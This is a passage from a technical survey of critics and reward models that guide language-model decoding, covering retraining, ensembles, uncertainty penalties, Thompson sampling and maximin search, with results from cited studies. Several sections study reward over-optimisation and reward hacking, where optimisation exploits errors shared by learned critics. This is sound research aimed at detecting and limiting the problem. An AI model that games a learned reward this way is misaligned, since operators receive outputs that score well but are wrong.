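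The methods differed more under stronger guidance. In summarisation, the rewards of the three competing critics declined once the KL divergence exceeded 0.4. At a divergence of 0.8, the retrained critic reached about 3.5, while the others were below 3.2. This is consistent with the other critics being unreliable on text far from the base model's usual output, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of retraining from that of the extra samples.

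From the second round on, this study labels each prefix with the score of the ending that the guided decoder wrote, whereas the exact-value argument requires scores for endings written by the base model. The critic therefore learns how well the previous round's decoder would finish the text, and what it learns to predict changes between rounds. Such a critic may suit a beam search, which will go on selecting good continuations, but reweighting tokens by its scores no longer samples from the target distribution. The results support training on the text that the search reaches, but the study doesn't test whether base-model completions would make better labels.

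### Critic error and reward error

All the figures in the table come from the same kind of learned reward model that supplied the training labels. They can show that the critic has become better at predicting that reward, but not that people would prefer the texts. The critic's total error has two parts:

critic's score − true value = (critic's score − exact value under the learned reward) + (exact value under the learned reward − true value)

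Retraining the critic on new completions reduces the first part, critic error, but does not change the second, reward error, no matter how much data the developer collects.

Removing critic error can make the results worse. Suppose a reward model scores a padded wrong answer 0.80 and a short correct one 0.70. The decoder picks the wrong answer 64% of the time if the critic adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 to these scores, and every time if the critic reproduces them exactly.

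To find out which error dominates, a developer can take prefixes the decoder selected, have the base model finish them, and score the results with the reward model. The difference between these scores and the critic's is the critic's error. The developer then asks people to judge some of the finished texts. If the judges disagree with the reward model, it needs new labels, and retraining the critic won't help. Retraining the reward model during the search may not be enough either. Ibarz and colleagues warn that robots can exploit a learned reward even when developers keep training it alongside the robot.

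As a supplementary check, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare guided replies with the base model's in the dialogue task. GPT-4 chose the replies from their full method 77.5% of the time, compared with 64.9% for the regression critic and 72.5% for a language model fine-tuned directly on preferences. This suggests that the gains didn't come only from errors in the reward model. But they didn't report results for one round and two rounds separately, and they didn't correct for length, though they did in their instruction-following test. GPT-4 and the reward model may also share some biases that people don't have.

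Retraining is more promising for tasks with checkable answers, such as Lean proofs, where a critic that predicts the reward better also predicts success better. An answer key for mathematics problems is nearly as good, but a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning still matches the key. If the operator also needs sound reasoning, rewarding that answer is an error that more completions won't reveal.

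### What the labels cost

In the ten-step example, one guided search writes as much text as 16 complete answers. The decoder keeps nine unfinished prefixes along the way, and having the base model finish each one once adds the equivalent of 4.5 answers. Finishing all 16 candidates at each of these steps would add 72. A reasonable compromise is to finish the kept prefix and one randomly chosen reject at each step, which adds nine. One completion per prefix is enough if there are many similar prefixes, because fitting the critic averages over them.

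Most of the computation then goes to the search. A developer can avoid running extra searches by saving the prefixes from those the system already runs for users. But users' questions rarely come with an answer key, so the labels for these prefixes usually depend on a reward model and include its errors.

The choice of problems also affects how much the critic can learn from each label. If the base model fails from every candidate, all the labels are zero and the critic can't learn which candidate is better. Ibarz and colleagues met this difficulty when training a robot to grasp objects, because its critic needed both successes and failures. They started with 200,000 attempts by a hand-written policy that succeeded 15–30% of the time. Their rule of thumb is to let the learned policy collect data only once it succeeds at least 20% of the time. For text, this favours problems that the base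 model sometimes solves.

Liu and colleagues estimate that their method needs eight times as much training computation as a critic trained once on fixed samples, and half as much as fine-tuning the language model on preferences. The total grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. Before running another round, a developer can compare the critic's scores with fresh completions on the prefixes that the newly retrained decoder selects. If the two already agree, another round would correct little.

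## Using several critics and reading their disagreement

Retraining corrects a critic only after the search has reached the text that the critic misjudges. While the system is running, the decoder still has to choose among candidates whose scores may be wrong. One way to find out which scores to trust is to train a group of critics, called an ensemble, and compare their scores.

The critics learn the same task from different random starting weights, and sometimes from different samples of the data. They all tend towards the same answer where training data is plentiful, but where it is scarce, many functions fit equally well and each critic learns one largely by chance. A wide spread between their scores is therefore a sign of epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data would reduce.

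### Uncertain scores and uncertain outcomes

A score can be exactly right even though the outcome is unpredictable. If the base model finishes a prefix correctly half the time, its true value is 0.5, and no amount of training data would make the result of a single completion predictable. Researchers call this second kind of uncertainty aleatoric. An ensemble can separate the two. If each critic i predicts a probability of success p_i, and p̄ is the average of these predictions, then

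p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_i(1 − p_i) + variance of the p_i

The left side is the total uncertainty about one completion. The first term on the right is aleatoric and the second is epistemic. If five critics all output 0.5, the total is 0.25 and all of it is aleatoric. If they output 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the average and the total don't change, but 0.08 of the total comes from disagreement. With a single critic that outputs 0.5, we can't distinguish these cases.

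Only epistemic uncertainty suggests that a score may be wrong, but aleatoric uncertainty is useful for other purposes. For example, *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) found that the two measures complement each other for selecting which reasoning steps to label.

### Ensembles of transition models

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) builds this separation into a planner called PETS. PETS trains five networks, each on a different random resample of the recorded transitions, and each network predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. To evaluate a sequence of actions, the planner simulates 20 copies of the robot and averages their rewards. In one version, each copy keeps one network for the whole simulation. Copies that share a network then differ because of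 the randomness it predicts, while the networks' averages differ because of a lack of data.

On four simulated tasks, PETS matched the final performance of PPO, a standard algorithm without a transition model, in fewer than 100 trials. In a comparison with simpler versions, the full version of PETS generally did best, followed by a single network that predicts a variance, an ensemble that doesn't, and a single network that doesn't. So predicting randomness helped more than using several networks. A text critic that outputs a probability already accounts for random outcomes, so the larger gain, from predicting randomness, has no obvious counterpart in text.

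ME-TRPO, the method Kurutach and colleagues developed for simulated robots, is better evidence for ensembles. Its transition models differ only in their starting weights and the order of the training examples. Policies trained with five models did better than policies trained with one, and using 10 or 20 improved them further, especially on harder tasks. The method also stops updating a policy when fewer than about 70% of the models predict an improvement.

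How the predictions were combined also mattered. When the team replaced ME-TRPO's random switching between transition models with the mean or median prediction, the policy overfitted on the running robot HalfCheetah, and its performance fell late in training. The mean or median acts as a single new transition model, which the search can exploit like any other. Random switching makes it harder for a policy to benefit from an error that only one model makes.

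### What averaging can remove

Suppose there are k critics, each with error variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the error in their mean score is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Averaging ten critics removes 90% of the error variance if their errors are independent, but only 18% if the errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.8. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of critics would remove only 20%. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this as an effective number of critics, k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the actual number.

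The table applies these formulas to ten critics, each with an error of standard deviation 0.1, choosing among 16 equally good candidates.

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of critics | Typical error of the mean score | Typical spread between critics | Overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
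| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.18 |

At ρ = 0.8, ten critics lower the winner's overestimate from 0.18 to 0.16. With a single critic, reducing the number of candidates from 16 to 11 would lower it by as much.

The spread between critics is largest when their mean is most accurate, and there is no spread when averaging doesn't reduce their error. An error that all the critics share does not show up as disagreement. In the ten-step example, ten critics might all score a candidate 0.63 either because the true probability is 0.63 or because it is 0.45 and they all make the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores can't distinguish such cases without an outside measure of quality or further assumptions.

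Disagreement can still be a useful warning when the critics' errors are highly correlated, because it only has to be larger where the errors are larger. In an earlier example, the critic's errors had a standard deviation of 0.05 for familiar candidates and 0.2 for unfamiliar ones. With ten critics and ρ = 0.8 in both groups, the typical spread would be 0.02 for familiar candidates and 0.08 for unfamiliar ones. But disagreement works as a warning only if the errors the critics share grow in the same places as their individual errors.

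Sometimes they don't, for instance when the fault is in the training labels. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) splits a critic's error into two parts:

score − value under the current base model = (score − value under the labelling model) + (value under the labelling model − value under the current base model)

The labelling model is the language model whose completions supplied the training labels. Critics trained on the same labels all share the second part, so comparing them can't reveal it. The critic's scores were too high on average when the paper measured success by having a weaker language model finish the solutions.

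### Reward-model ensembles in 2023

The first large tests on language models used reward models that score whole answers. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained five much smaller reward models on its preferences, using the same data but different random seeds. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They then used the small models to select the best of up to 12,500 answers and checked the choice with the large one.

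Ensembles of small reward models (44 million parameters each) improved the final result over a single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the members' scores still led to over-optimisation, while two rules that give lower scores to answers the members disagree on did not. Four members gave most of the benefit, and a fifth added little.

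The same study provides some of the best evidence that disagreement can signal exploitation. When the team trained a language model to maximise the average score, the variance between the reward models' scores roughly tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5 times with noisy ones. Training was moving the language model towards answers that some reward models overrated and others did not.

The design was favourable to ensembles, however. The large reward model defined quality, so its own biases never counted as errors.

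Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. They fine-tuned each model five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 models in each group were about equally accurate on held-out data.

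The reward models differed once search was involved. The team had one reward model choose the best of several summaries and the others score that choice. The table shows average scores for reward models with 3 billion parameters.

| Candidates | Score from the reward model that chose | Score from others with the same pretrained model | Score from others with a different pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
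| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

When one reward model picked the best of 64 candidates, reward models built on a different pretrained model scored that winner 0.53 lower than it did. Reward models built on the same pretrained model scored the winner only 0.25 lower, so they detected less than half of the gap. Across two tasks and three sizes, the share they detected ranged from 27% to 59%. The full overestimate may be larger still, because all 25 reward models were trained on the same preference data.

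With 64 candidates, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the language model's ordinary output 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for an average of five reward models that shared a pretrained model, and 90.0% for an average of five with different pretrained models. On a dialogue task, both kinds of ensemble beat a single reward model in a separate check by a prompted language model, but the check found no significant difference between them.

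Even in the more varied ensembles, the members shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used one to train a dialogue system, about half of its answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. The team suggests that the members disagree about borderline cases but extrapolate in the same direction far from the data, where all their scores would need to reflect uncertainty. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) later formalised this limit, showing that as an ensemble grows, the optimised system approaches the one that maximises the members' average reward, including any bias they share.

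### What newer tests add

Both 2023 studies used ensemble members of at most 3 billion parameters, and each built them from a single family of language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested whether more variety would help by averaging the verdicts of four language models, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, and training one of them to maximise the average on school mathematics problems. Using different families did not prevent over-optimisation. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the average verdict kept improving. The evaluators were prompted language models rather than trained critics, and one of them was the model being trained, which may have made exploitation easier.

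Other recent results are more encouraging. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) estimated the uncertainty of process reward models by randomly switching off parts of the network (dropout) and comparing the resulting scores. The reward models were less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of reasoning, and this loss of accuracy correlated strongly with a rise in measured uncertainty. This supports using disagreement to recognise unfamiliar problems, but it is weaker evidence that disagreement can identify the overrated candidate among 16 continuations of the same prefix.

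*Wrong Together* (2026) comes closer to that question, although it studied language models that simulate users. It used AUC to measure how well disagreement identifies invalid estimates. AUC here is the probability that an invalid estimate shows more disagreement than a valid one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.87 for differences between two quantities, which was 0.16 higher than for absolute levels. It was 0.88 with only one language model from each family. The result for differences is the relevant one for decoding, because a decoder needs only the differences between its candidates.

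Critics can also give the same answer very different scores while agreeing on which candidate is best. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) reports a median variance above 3.81 between ten reward models' scores for the same answer. But as Eisenstein and colleagues explain, training on ranked pairs leaves a reward model free to add any constant to all its scores for a prompt, and these constants can create a large spread. A developer can remove them by subtracting each critic's average over the 16 candidates before measuring disagreement.

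The clearest negative result comes from robotics. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) trained three transition models on the same fixed image encoder to predict how a robot arm pushes a block. For predictions one step ahead under familiar conditions, the models' disagreement ranked the errors fairly well, with a correlation of 0.56, but over long simulated sequences it was nearly useless. On a slippery floor, prediction error rose to 2.8 times its usual level while disagreement fell by 23%. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the block's motion, raised disagreement more than any change in friction.

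Khan and Šiljak traced the fault to the transition models, which didn't account for how the block had responded to earlier pushes. No member of the ensemble represented the slippery floor, so their predictions didn't differ over it, and Khan and Šiljak don't expect a more varied ensemble to help. The three members had much less training than the original system, but the researchers found the same fault there. Critics for text could fail in the same way if they share a network that doesn't represent a certain kind of reasoning error.

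### Separate critics, several heads or dropout

An ensemble of large critics can take more compute than the text generation it guides. In the ten-step example, nine extra critics would read as much text as 144 complete answers contain. If the system has a reliable checker, the base model could instead write the same amount of text as 16 fresh completions for each of the two highest-scoring candidates at every step. Errors in the estimates from these completions would be independent of the critics' errors, though writing text usually takes longer than reading it.

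The critics in an ensemble can share most of the network to save compute. In the table, the backbone is the large language model that processes the text, and a head is the small final part that turns the backbone's output into a score. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) are small trainable additions to the backbone's layers.

| Ensemble | Extra training | Extra computation per score | What the members share |
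|---|---|---|---|
| Critics with different pretrained models | A fine-tuning run for each | A full pass for each | Usually the labels |
| Critics with the same pretrained model | A fine-tuning run for each | A full pass for each | Labels and pretraining |
| Adapters on one backbone | A lighter run for each | About a full pass for each | Labels and most weights |
| Several heads on one backbone | Very little | Almost none | Labels and all of the backbone's features |
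| Dropout at run time | None, if training used dropout | A full pass for each sample | Everything except the parts switched off |

Heads add by far the fewest parameters. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) put ten of them on a language model with 2 billion parameters, with only 20,480 trainable parameters in total. But simple heads trained on the same features and labels tend towards the same solution wherever the data determines it. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways of measuring uncertainty in reward models, therefore includes a penalty that keeps each head close to its own random starting weights unless the data pulls it away.

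Evidence on how well ensembles of heads work is mixed. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three heads protected against overoptimisation about as well as three separate reward models, but quality was again measured by a larger reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of heads. *RewardUQ* found that the size of the reward model and the choice of starting model mattered most, so improving the critic may help more than improving the measure of its uncertainty.

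Dropout has a theoretical weakness in that it explores variations around one solution, whereas separately trained networks can reach quite different ones (*On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing*, 2024). The results in robotics are less clear. In *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning by Integrating Dropout Uncertainty* (2023), a planner that used dropout earned almost four times the average return of PETS on a walking task, while an older dropout-based method failed on all but the simplest task. The planners also differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropout.

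Other methods need only one critic. *Robust Search with Uncertainty-Aware Value Models for Language Model Reasoning* (2025) gives the critic an extra branch that outputs a range of plausible values, and *From Curiosity to Caution* uses a second network's prediction error as a sign of unfamiliar text.

A developer who can run separate critics gains more from making them different than from adding more of them. Averaging two critics whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 reduces the variance by 20%, slightly more than averaging ten critics with a correlation of 0.8. It makes sense to start with heads, because they need little extra compute, and to use critics with different pretrained models only if the heads fail the following check.

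### Does disagreement predict error where the search goes?

The developer runs the guided decoder on problems with known answers and saves all 16 candidates at, say, 100 steps. The base model then finishes each candidate 16 times to estimate its true value. This takes 25,600 completions, about as much text as 800 guided searches, but the developer only has to do it once for each version of the system.

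Next, for each step, the developer takes each critic's scores for the 16 candidates and subtracts their average, then does the same with the measured success rates. This leaves how far each candidate is above or below the average, which is what the planner acts on. The developer then sorts the candidates by how much the critics disagree about this difference and checks whether the critics' mean score is less accurate where they disagree most.

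Sixteen completions give a noisy estimate of the true probability, with a standard deviation of 0.125 when that probability is 0.5. Afrin and Shihab show that noise in the measure of quality looks exactly like an error shared by all the critics, so it would make the ensemble seem worse than it is. They therefore use two independent measures. The developer can do the same by splitting the completions into two groups of eight, calculating a critic's error against each group, and multiplying the two errors. Averaged over many candidates, this product estimates the critic's squared error without the noise. Applied to two different critics, the same calculation gives the covariance of their errors, and from that the correlation ρ. The correlation between the critics' scores cannot replace ρ, because the scores of two accurate critics would also agree.

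If the critics' errors are no larger on the candidates they disagree about most, their disagreement can't help choose which continuation to keep. Disagreement may still be higher on problems where the critics do badly overall. In that case it can help decide which problems need more samples or a person's attention.

The developer should run the same test on ordinary samples from the base model. If disagreement predicts error on those samples but not on the candidates the search selects, the search is the likely cause. With ten critics and ρ = 0.8, about 98% of the error variance in the mean score comes from errors that all ten share. A planner that maximises the mean therefore selects mostly for shared errors, and more strongly as the number of candidates grows. A result obtained with 4 candidates per step may not hold with 64, so the test needs repeating whenever the search becomes wider.

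## Penalising or favouring uncertain continuations

Disagreement between critics can show which scores to distrust, but the decoder still needs a rule for acting on it. The simplest rule replaces each candidate's score with

mean score − λ · u

where u is the standard deviation of the critics' scores for that candidate. A positive λ moves uncertain candidates down the ranking, which is pessimism. A negative λ moves them up, which is optimism. Methods that learn from fixed datasets in reinforcement learning are mostly pessimistic, while work on language models often goes the other way.

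### Subtracting the estimated error

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't try a doubtful action and learn from the result, so it has to allow for errors in advance. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, started from the method of Janner and colleagues, which trains a policy on short simulated rollouts, and changed the reward to

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) estimates the transition model's error for action a in state s. Suppose that u is never below the true error, and that λ = γ · r_max/(1 − γ), where r_max is the largest reward per step. A policy's penalised return in the simulation is then never higher than its real return. The policy with the highest penalised return, π̂, satisfies

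real return of π̂ ≥ real return of π − 2λ · ε(π)

for every policy π, where ε(π) is the discounted total of u along π's simulated path. The agent therefore does nearly as well as any policy that stays where the transition model is accurate. It can still leave the data when the extra reward outweighs the penalty.

The guarantee is too strict to use directly. With γ = 0.99 and a largest reward of 1, λ is 99, so an error of 0.01 cancels almost the whole reward for a step. Yu, Thomas and colleagues therefore tune λ. They estimate u, also without a guarantee, by training several transition models that each predict a mean and a standard deviation for the next state, and taking the largest standard deviation.

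*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account, describes the penalty in such methods as typically measuring disagreement between models. A predicted standard deviation differs because it also includes randomness in the outcome, and this difference matters for text. If a critic predicts a success probability p, the standard deviation of the outcome is √(p(1 − p)). A decoder that subtracted this from p with weight λ = 1 would rank a candidate with a 1% chance of success above one with a 10% chance. A text decoder's penalty should therefore cover only epistemic uncertainty.

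The penalty raised the average score on 11 of 12 standard datasets for simulated robots. The exception was the one-legged Hopper with a mixture of medium and expert data, where the score fell from 56.0 to 23.7. In another test, the data came from a robot learning to run, and the agent had to make it jump as well. The agent earned a return of 4,017 with the penalty and 2,971 without it, compared with 1,809 for the best run in the data, so the penalty did not confine it to what the data contained. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the penalty to PPO to train policies for real robots.

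The evidence from Sims and colleagues that such penalties worked mainly by correcting the critic makes the idea worth testing on text.

### Sending uncertain actions to a bad end state

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a cut-off instead of a gradual penalty. It trains four transition models and measures the largest distance between any two of their predictions. If this distance exceeds a threshold, the simulation moves the agent to a state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step.

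Let R be the largest reward or penalty per step, let κ equal R, and let α be the largest error in the transitions that count as known. If the starting states are known and the planning is exact, the learned policy falls short of the best possible one by at most

4γ · R · α/(1 − γ)² + 2R/(1 − γ) · E[γ^T]

where T is the number of steps before the best policy first enters unknown territory. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, returns lie between −100 and 100. If the best policy stays in known territory for 500 steps, the second term is only 1.3. If it leaves after 50 steps, the term is 121, and the guarantee is almost worthless. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method restricted to the same data can do much better. The first term is also very loose, since an α of 0.01 makes it 396.

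The experiments are more encouraging. MOReL had the best average result in 12 of 20 combinations of robot and dataset. Without the HALT state, the same planner at first did about as well as some earlier methods, but on three of the four robots its real performance fell after a few hundred updates. With the HALT state, performance rose almost steadily, and the return in the pessimistic simulation never rose far above the real return.

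On the 12 datasets that Yu, Thomas and colleagues used, MOReL averaged 64.4 and MOPO 36.6, on a scale where 100 is expert performance, but MOPO scored higher on all four datasets for the running robot HalfCheetah. Yu, Thomas and colleagues see an advantage in a gradual penalty because it lets the policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states.

Neither penalising nor favouring uncertainty makes up for missing data. When the data came from random actions instead of a partly trained policy, MOReL's return on Hopper fell from 3,642 to 2,354.

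### Can the agent test its choice?

Suppose an agent chooses ten times between a familiar option worth 0.50 and an unfamiliar one that is worth either 0.60 or 0.30, with equal probability. The unfamiliar option averages 0.45. If the agent learns nothing from its choices, it should always take the familiar option, which earns 5.0 in total. If a single try reveals the unfamiliar option's value, the agent does better to be optimistic and try it first, which earns 5.4 on average because the agent can then take the better option the other nine times.

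Yu, Thomas and colleagues draw the same distinction. When an agent can keep collecting data, its errors about unfamiliar states lead it to explore them, and the results correct the errors, but without new data the same errors only do harm.

A planner that can't test its choice may need to penalise uncertainty, because it has only noisy scores instead of the average values, and it tends to choose the candidates with the noisiest scores. In an earlier example, half of the candidates were familiar, with a true value of 0.5 and critic errors of 0.05, and half were unfamiliar, with a true value of 0.4 and errors of 0.2. The table shows what happens with 16 candidates if the decoder knows the size of these errors.

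| Rule | How often an unfamiliar candidate wins | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Add one standard deviation | 99% | 0.40 |
| Use the score alone | 82% | 0.42 |
| Subtract one standard deviation | 36% | 0.46 |
| Subtract two standard deviations | 8% | 0.49 |

The penalty works roughly like Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction, which lowers high scores more when they are noisier. But it helps here partly because the unfamiliar candidates really are worse. If their true value were 0.6, subtracting two standard deviations would lower the winner's average true value from 0.60 to 0.55.

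Best-of-N without a checker resembles the offline case, because the user receives one answer and the system can't find out whether it was right. Several methods for language models are pessimistic when choosing that answer. *From Curiosity to Caution* subtracts a multiple of the estimated uncertainty from the reward model's score. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) uses the lower end of a confidence interval for the reward, and proves a guarantee that weakens when the training data covers the best answers poorly. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* reports consistent gains from conservative scores on problems that combine text with images. Penalising the decoder for moving away from the base model is also a form of pessimism, and doesn't require an uncertainty estimate.

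### Thompson sampling in guided search

By contrast, a search that keeps several prefixes often fails because the critic underrates a viable one, which the search then prunes. Penalising uncertainty would make this worse if the prefix is also unfamiliar. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), who had documented the pruning problem in their study of scaling flaws, therefore gave uncertain candidates a better chance of being kept in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*.

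Their critic has an extra branch with ten components, and each random weighting of these components gives a slightly different critic. The search draws one of these critics, keeps the candidate that critic scores highest, and repeats with new draws until it has enough different candidates. This is a form of Thompson sampling, a 1933 method that picks each option with about the probability that it is the best.

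For example, suppose candidate A scores 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and candidate B scores 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.20. A decoder that ranks candidates by the mean always picks A, while one that ranks them by the mean plus one standard deviation picks B. If the draws are independent and normally distributed, Thompson sampling picks B 31% of the time.

The team tested this with the language model Mistral 7B on the school word problems of GSM8K. The table shows coverage.

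| Finished solutions | Repeated sampling | Ordinary guided search | Uncertainty-aware search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9% | 75.4% | 67.8% |
| 8 | 84.7% | 84.0% | 87.5% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 85.8% | 90.5% |

Favouring uncertain candidates did 7.6 percentage points worse than ordinary guided search with one solution per problem, but 4.7 points better with 16, because coverage counts a problem as solved if any of the 16 is correct. A user might see little of this gain without a checker to find the correct solution.

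Repeated sampling still did as well at 16 solutions, with about an eighth of the text.

The results also don't show that optimism caused the gain. When the team added one standard deviation to each score, coverage was lower than with the ordinary critic. They argue that such a bonus selects very uncertain candidates almost regardless of their average score. Thompson sampling also makes the chosen prefixes more varied, and the same researchers had already found that an almost uniform random draw kept a viable prefix more often than taking the critic's top eight. Both alternatives in the new comparison were deterministic, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the uncertainty estimates and how much from the randomness.

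There is some evidence that the uncertainty estimates helped most where the choice was hardest. On saved selection steps, the new method reduced failures by 14% when few candidates were viable and by 6% when more were. But Yu, Li and Wang report that using uncertainty did not help on the harder MATH problems, where the critic was too weak, and they recommend improving the critic first in such cases.

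### A wrong step that scores 0.85

*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* includes an example from a real beam search on a MATH problem. A process reward model gave 0.85 to a step with a calculation error and 0.76 to a correct step. Repeated scoring with dropout gave a variance of 0.032 (standard deviation 0.18) for the incorrect step and 0.001 (standard deviation 0.03) for the correct one.

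| Rule | Wrong step | Correct step | Step chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.85 | 0.76 | Wrong |
| Subtract one standard deviation | 0.67 | 0.73 | Correct |
| Add one standard deviation | 1.03 | 0.79 | Wrong |

Any λ above 0.61 selects the correct step. Thompson sampling with independent normal draws would select it about 31% of the time.

This example supports pessimism, but the paper also describes the opposite case, where a correct step in unusual wording gets a low score with high variance. A penalty for uncertainty would lower that score further.

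The proposed search runs each candidate through the critic seven times with dropout and uses the variance of the scores to separate certain candidates from uncertain ones. An uncertain candidate gets more critic runs if its mean score plus a bonus comes close to that of the best certain candidate. The search then allocates continuations in proportion to each candidate's exp(mean score/0.2), without adding the variance to the score or subtracting it.

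Extra runs make the mean more precise, but they can't correct an error that remains after averaging. If the wrong step still averages 0.85 after many runs and competes only with the correct step, it receives 61% of the continuations and the correct step receives 39%. The search keeps the correct step because it divides continuations between the two, not because the correct step has low variance.

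The team tested the method on 15 pairings of a language model with a process reward model, using budgets from 4 to 256 candidate paths. One version keeps its settings fixed, and the other uses a small trained controller to adjust them during the search. DORA, the strongest competitor, divides the search between distinct lines of reasoning. The table shows averages over all pairings and budgets, calculated from the published results for each pairing.

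| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 64.1% | 10.6% |
| Beam search | 64.6% | 10.6% |
| DORA | 68.8% | 13.6% |
| Uncertainty-aware search, fixed settings | 70.6% | 15.9% |
| Uncertainty-aware search, trained controller | 72.4% | 17.4% |

The paper's text gives 73.7% for the trained controller on MATH-500, but its results for each pair average 72.4%, which makes the lead over DORA 3.6 points instead of the stated 4.9. The comparison accounts for the extra scoring because every method had the same total budget. Writing one step took about as long as running the critic 18 times.

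Removing the uncertainty estimates from the fixed version lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 2.1 to 6.8 points in three pairs. But the version without them scored each candidate only once, so part of the loss may come from no longer averaging several scores.

### A theorem in which the bonus changes nothing

The same paper offers a theoretical argument for optimism. Let ε be the probability that a step offers at least one unfamiliar candidate. Under the paper's assumptions, a search that trusts a single critic loses accuracy in proportion to the number of steps, T. A search that averages K_t random draws of the critic at step t, and adds the bonus

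√(2 ln t / K_t)

to each average, loses at most on the order of ε√(T ln T), provided that K_t grows in proportion to t.

The bonus depends on the step and the number of draws, but not on the candidate. Adding it to all 16 scores therefore does not change their order, and neither would subtracting it. The better bound comes entirely from averaging more draws and gives no reason to favour uncertain candidates. In the practical method, the bonus only makes it easier for uncertain candidates to qualify for extra critic runs.

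The proof also assumes that the draws are right on average for every candidate, which isn't true of critics that share errors. The bound is also weak for short searches. With ten steps, K_t = t and ε = 0.1, its main term allows a loss of 1.4, but accuracy can't fall by more than 1.

### Pessimism about a set of prefixes

Joo and Klabjan address shared errors directly, with a method they call maximin search. When the decoder keeps several prefixes, it chooses the set that maximises

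total score − B · √(sum of K_ij over all i and j in the set)

K_ij is the similarity of prefixes i and j in the critic's internal representation of the text, from 0 for unrelated prefixes to 1 for identical ones. Joo and Klabjan assume that the critic makes similar errors on similar prefixes, and B limits how large and how irregular those errors can be. They prove that, under this assumption, the subtracted term equals the largest total error the critic could make on the set. The method therefore picks the set with the highest worst-case total value.

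For example, suppose the decoder keeps two of three prefixes and B is 0.2. Prefixes A and B′ score 0.63 and 0.62 and have a similarity of 0.95. Prefix C scores 0.55 and has a similarity of 0.05 to A. Ordinary beam search keeps A and B′. Maximin search scores that pair at 1.25 − 0.39 = 0.86 and scores A and C at 1.18 − 0.29 = 0.89, so it keeps A and C. The search can then still continue from C if the critic has overrated the reasoning that A and B′ share.

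The penalty has no effect if the decoder keeps only one prefix. Every prefix has a similarity of 1 to itself, so each candidate loses the same amount, B. In the ten-step example, where the decoder keeps one candidate per step, maximin search would make the same choices as before.

Joo and Klabjan report average gains of 17–35% over ordinary guided beam search, and the best result in 14 of 16 settings. Four of those 14 results are ties. The gains are relative, and small baselines on AIME inflate them. For example, an increase from 4.4% to 8.9% counts as a gain of about 100%. The average gain in their results table is about 2 percentage points, and the relative gains calculated from that table average between 3% and 28%, depending on the language model and budget.

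The results on MATH-500 are more reliable than those on the much smaller AIME sets. On MATH-500, maximin search beat guided beam search by 0.6 to 4.4 points and best-of-N by 0.4 to 4.4 points. It added only about 0.3% to the running time, so a developer whose decoder already keeps several prefixes loses little by trying it.

Maximin search also lost less accuracy than guided beam search when the team added noise to the scores on 100 MATH problems. At a noise standard deviation of 1.0, accuracy fell by 1.4% of its original level for maximin search and by 12.7% for guided beam search. But the noise was independent for each score, whereas the method's guarantee concerns errors that similar prefixes share.

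B is hard to choose. Joo and Klabjan don't have true values for the steps, so they use the largest variation in the critic's scores within a solution instead. They acknowledge that this isn't a consistent estimate of the critic's error. On the same 100 problems, the adaptive rule reached 79% accuracy and ordinary guided beam search reached 76%. Fixed values of B gave between 71% and 78%, so a badly chosen B can cancel the benefit.

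### When the lowest plausible reward rejects every answer

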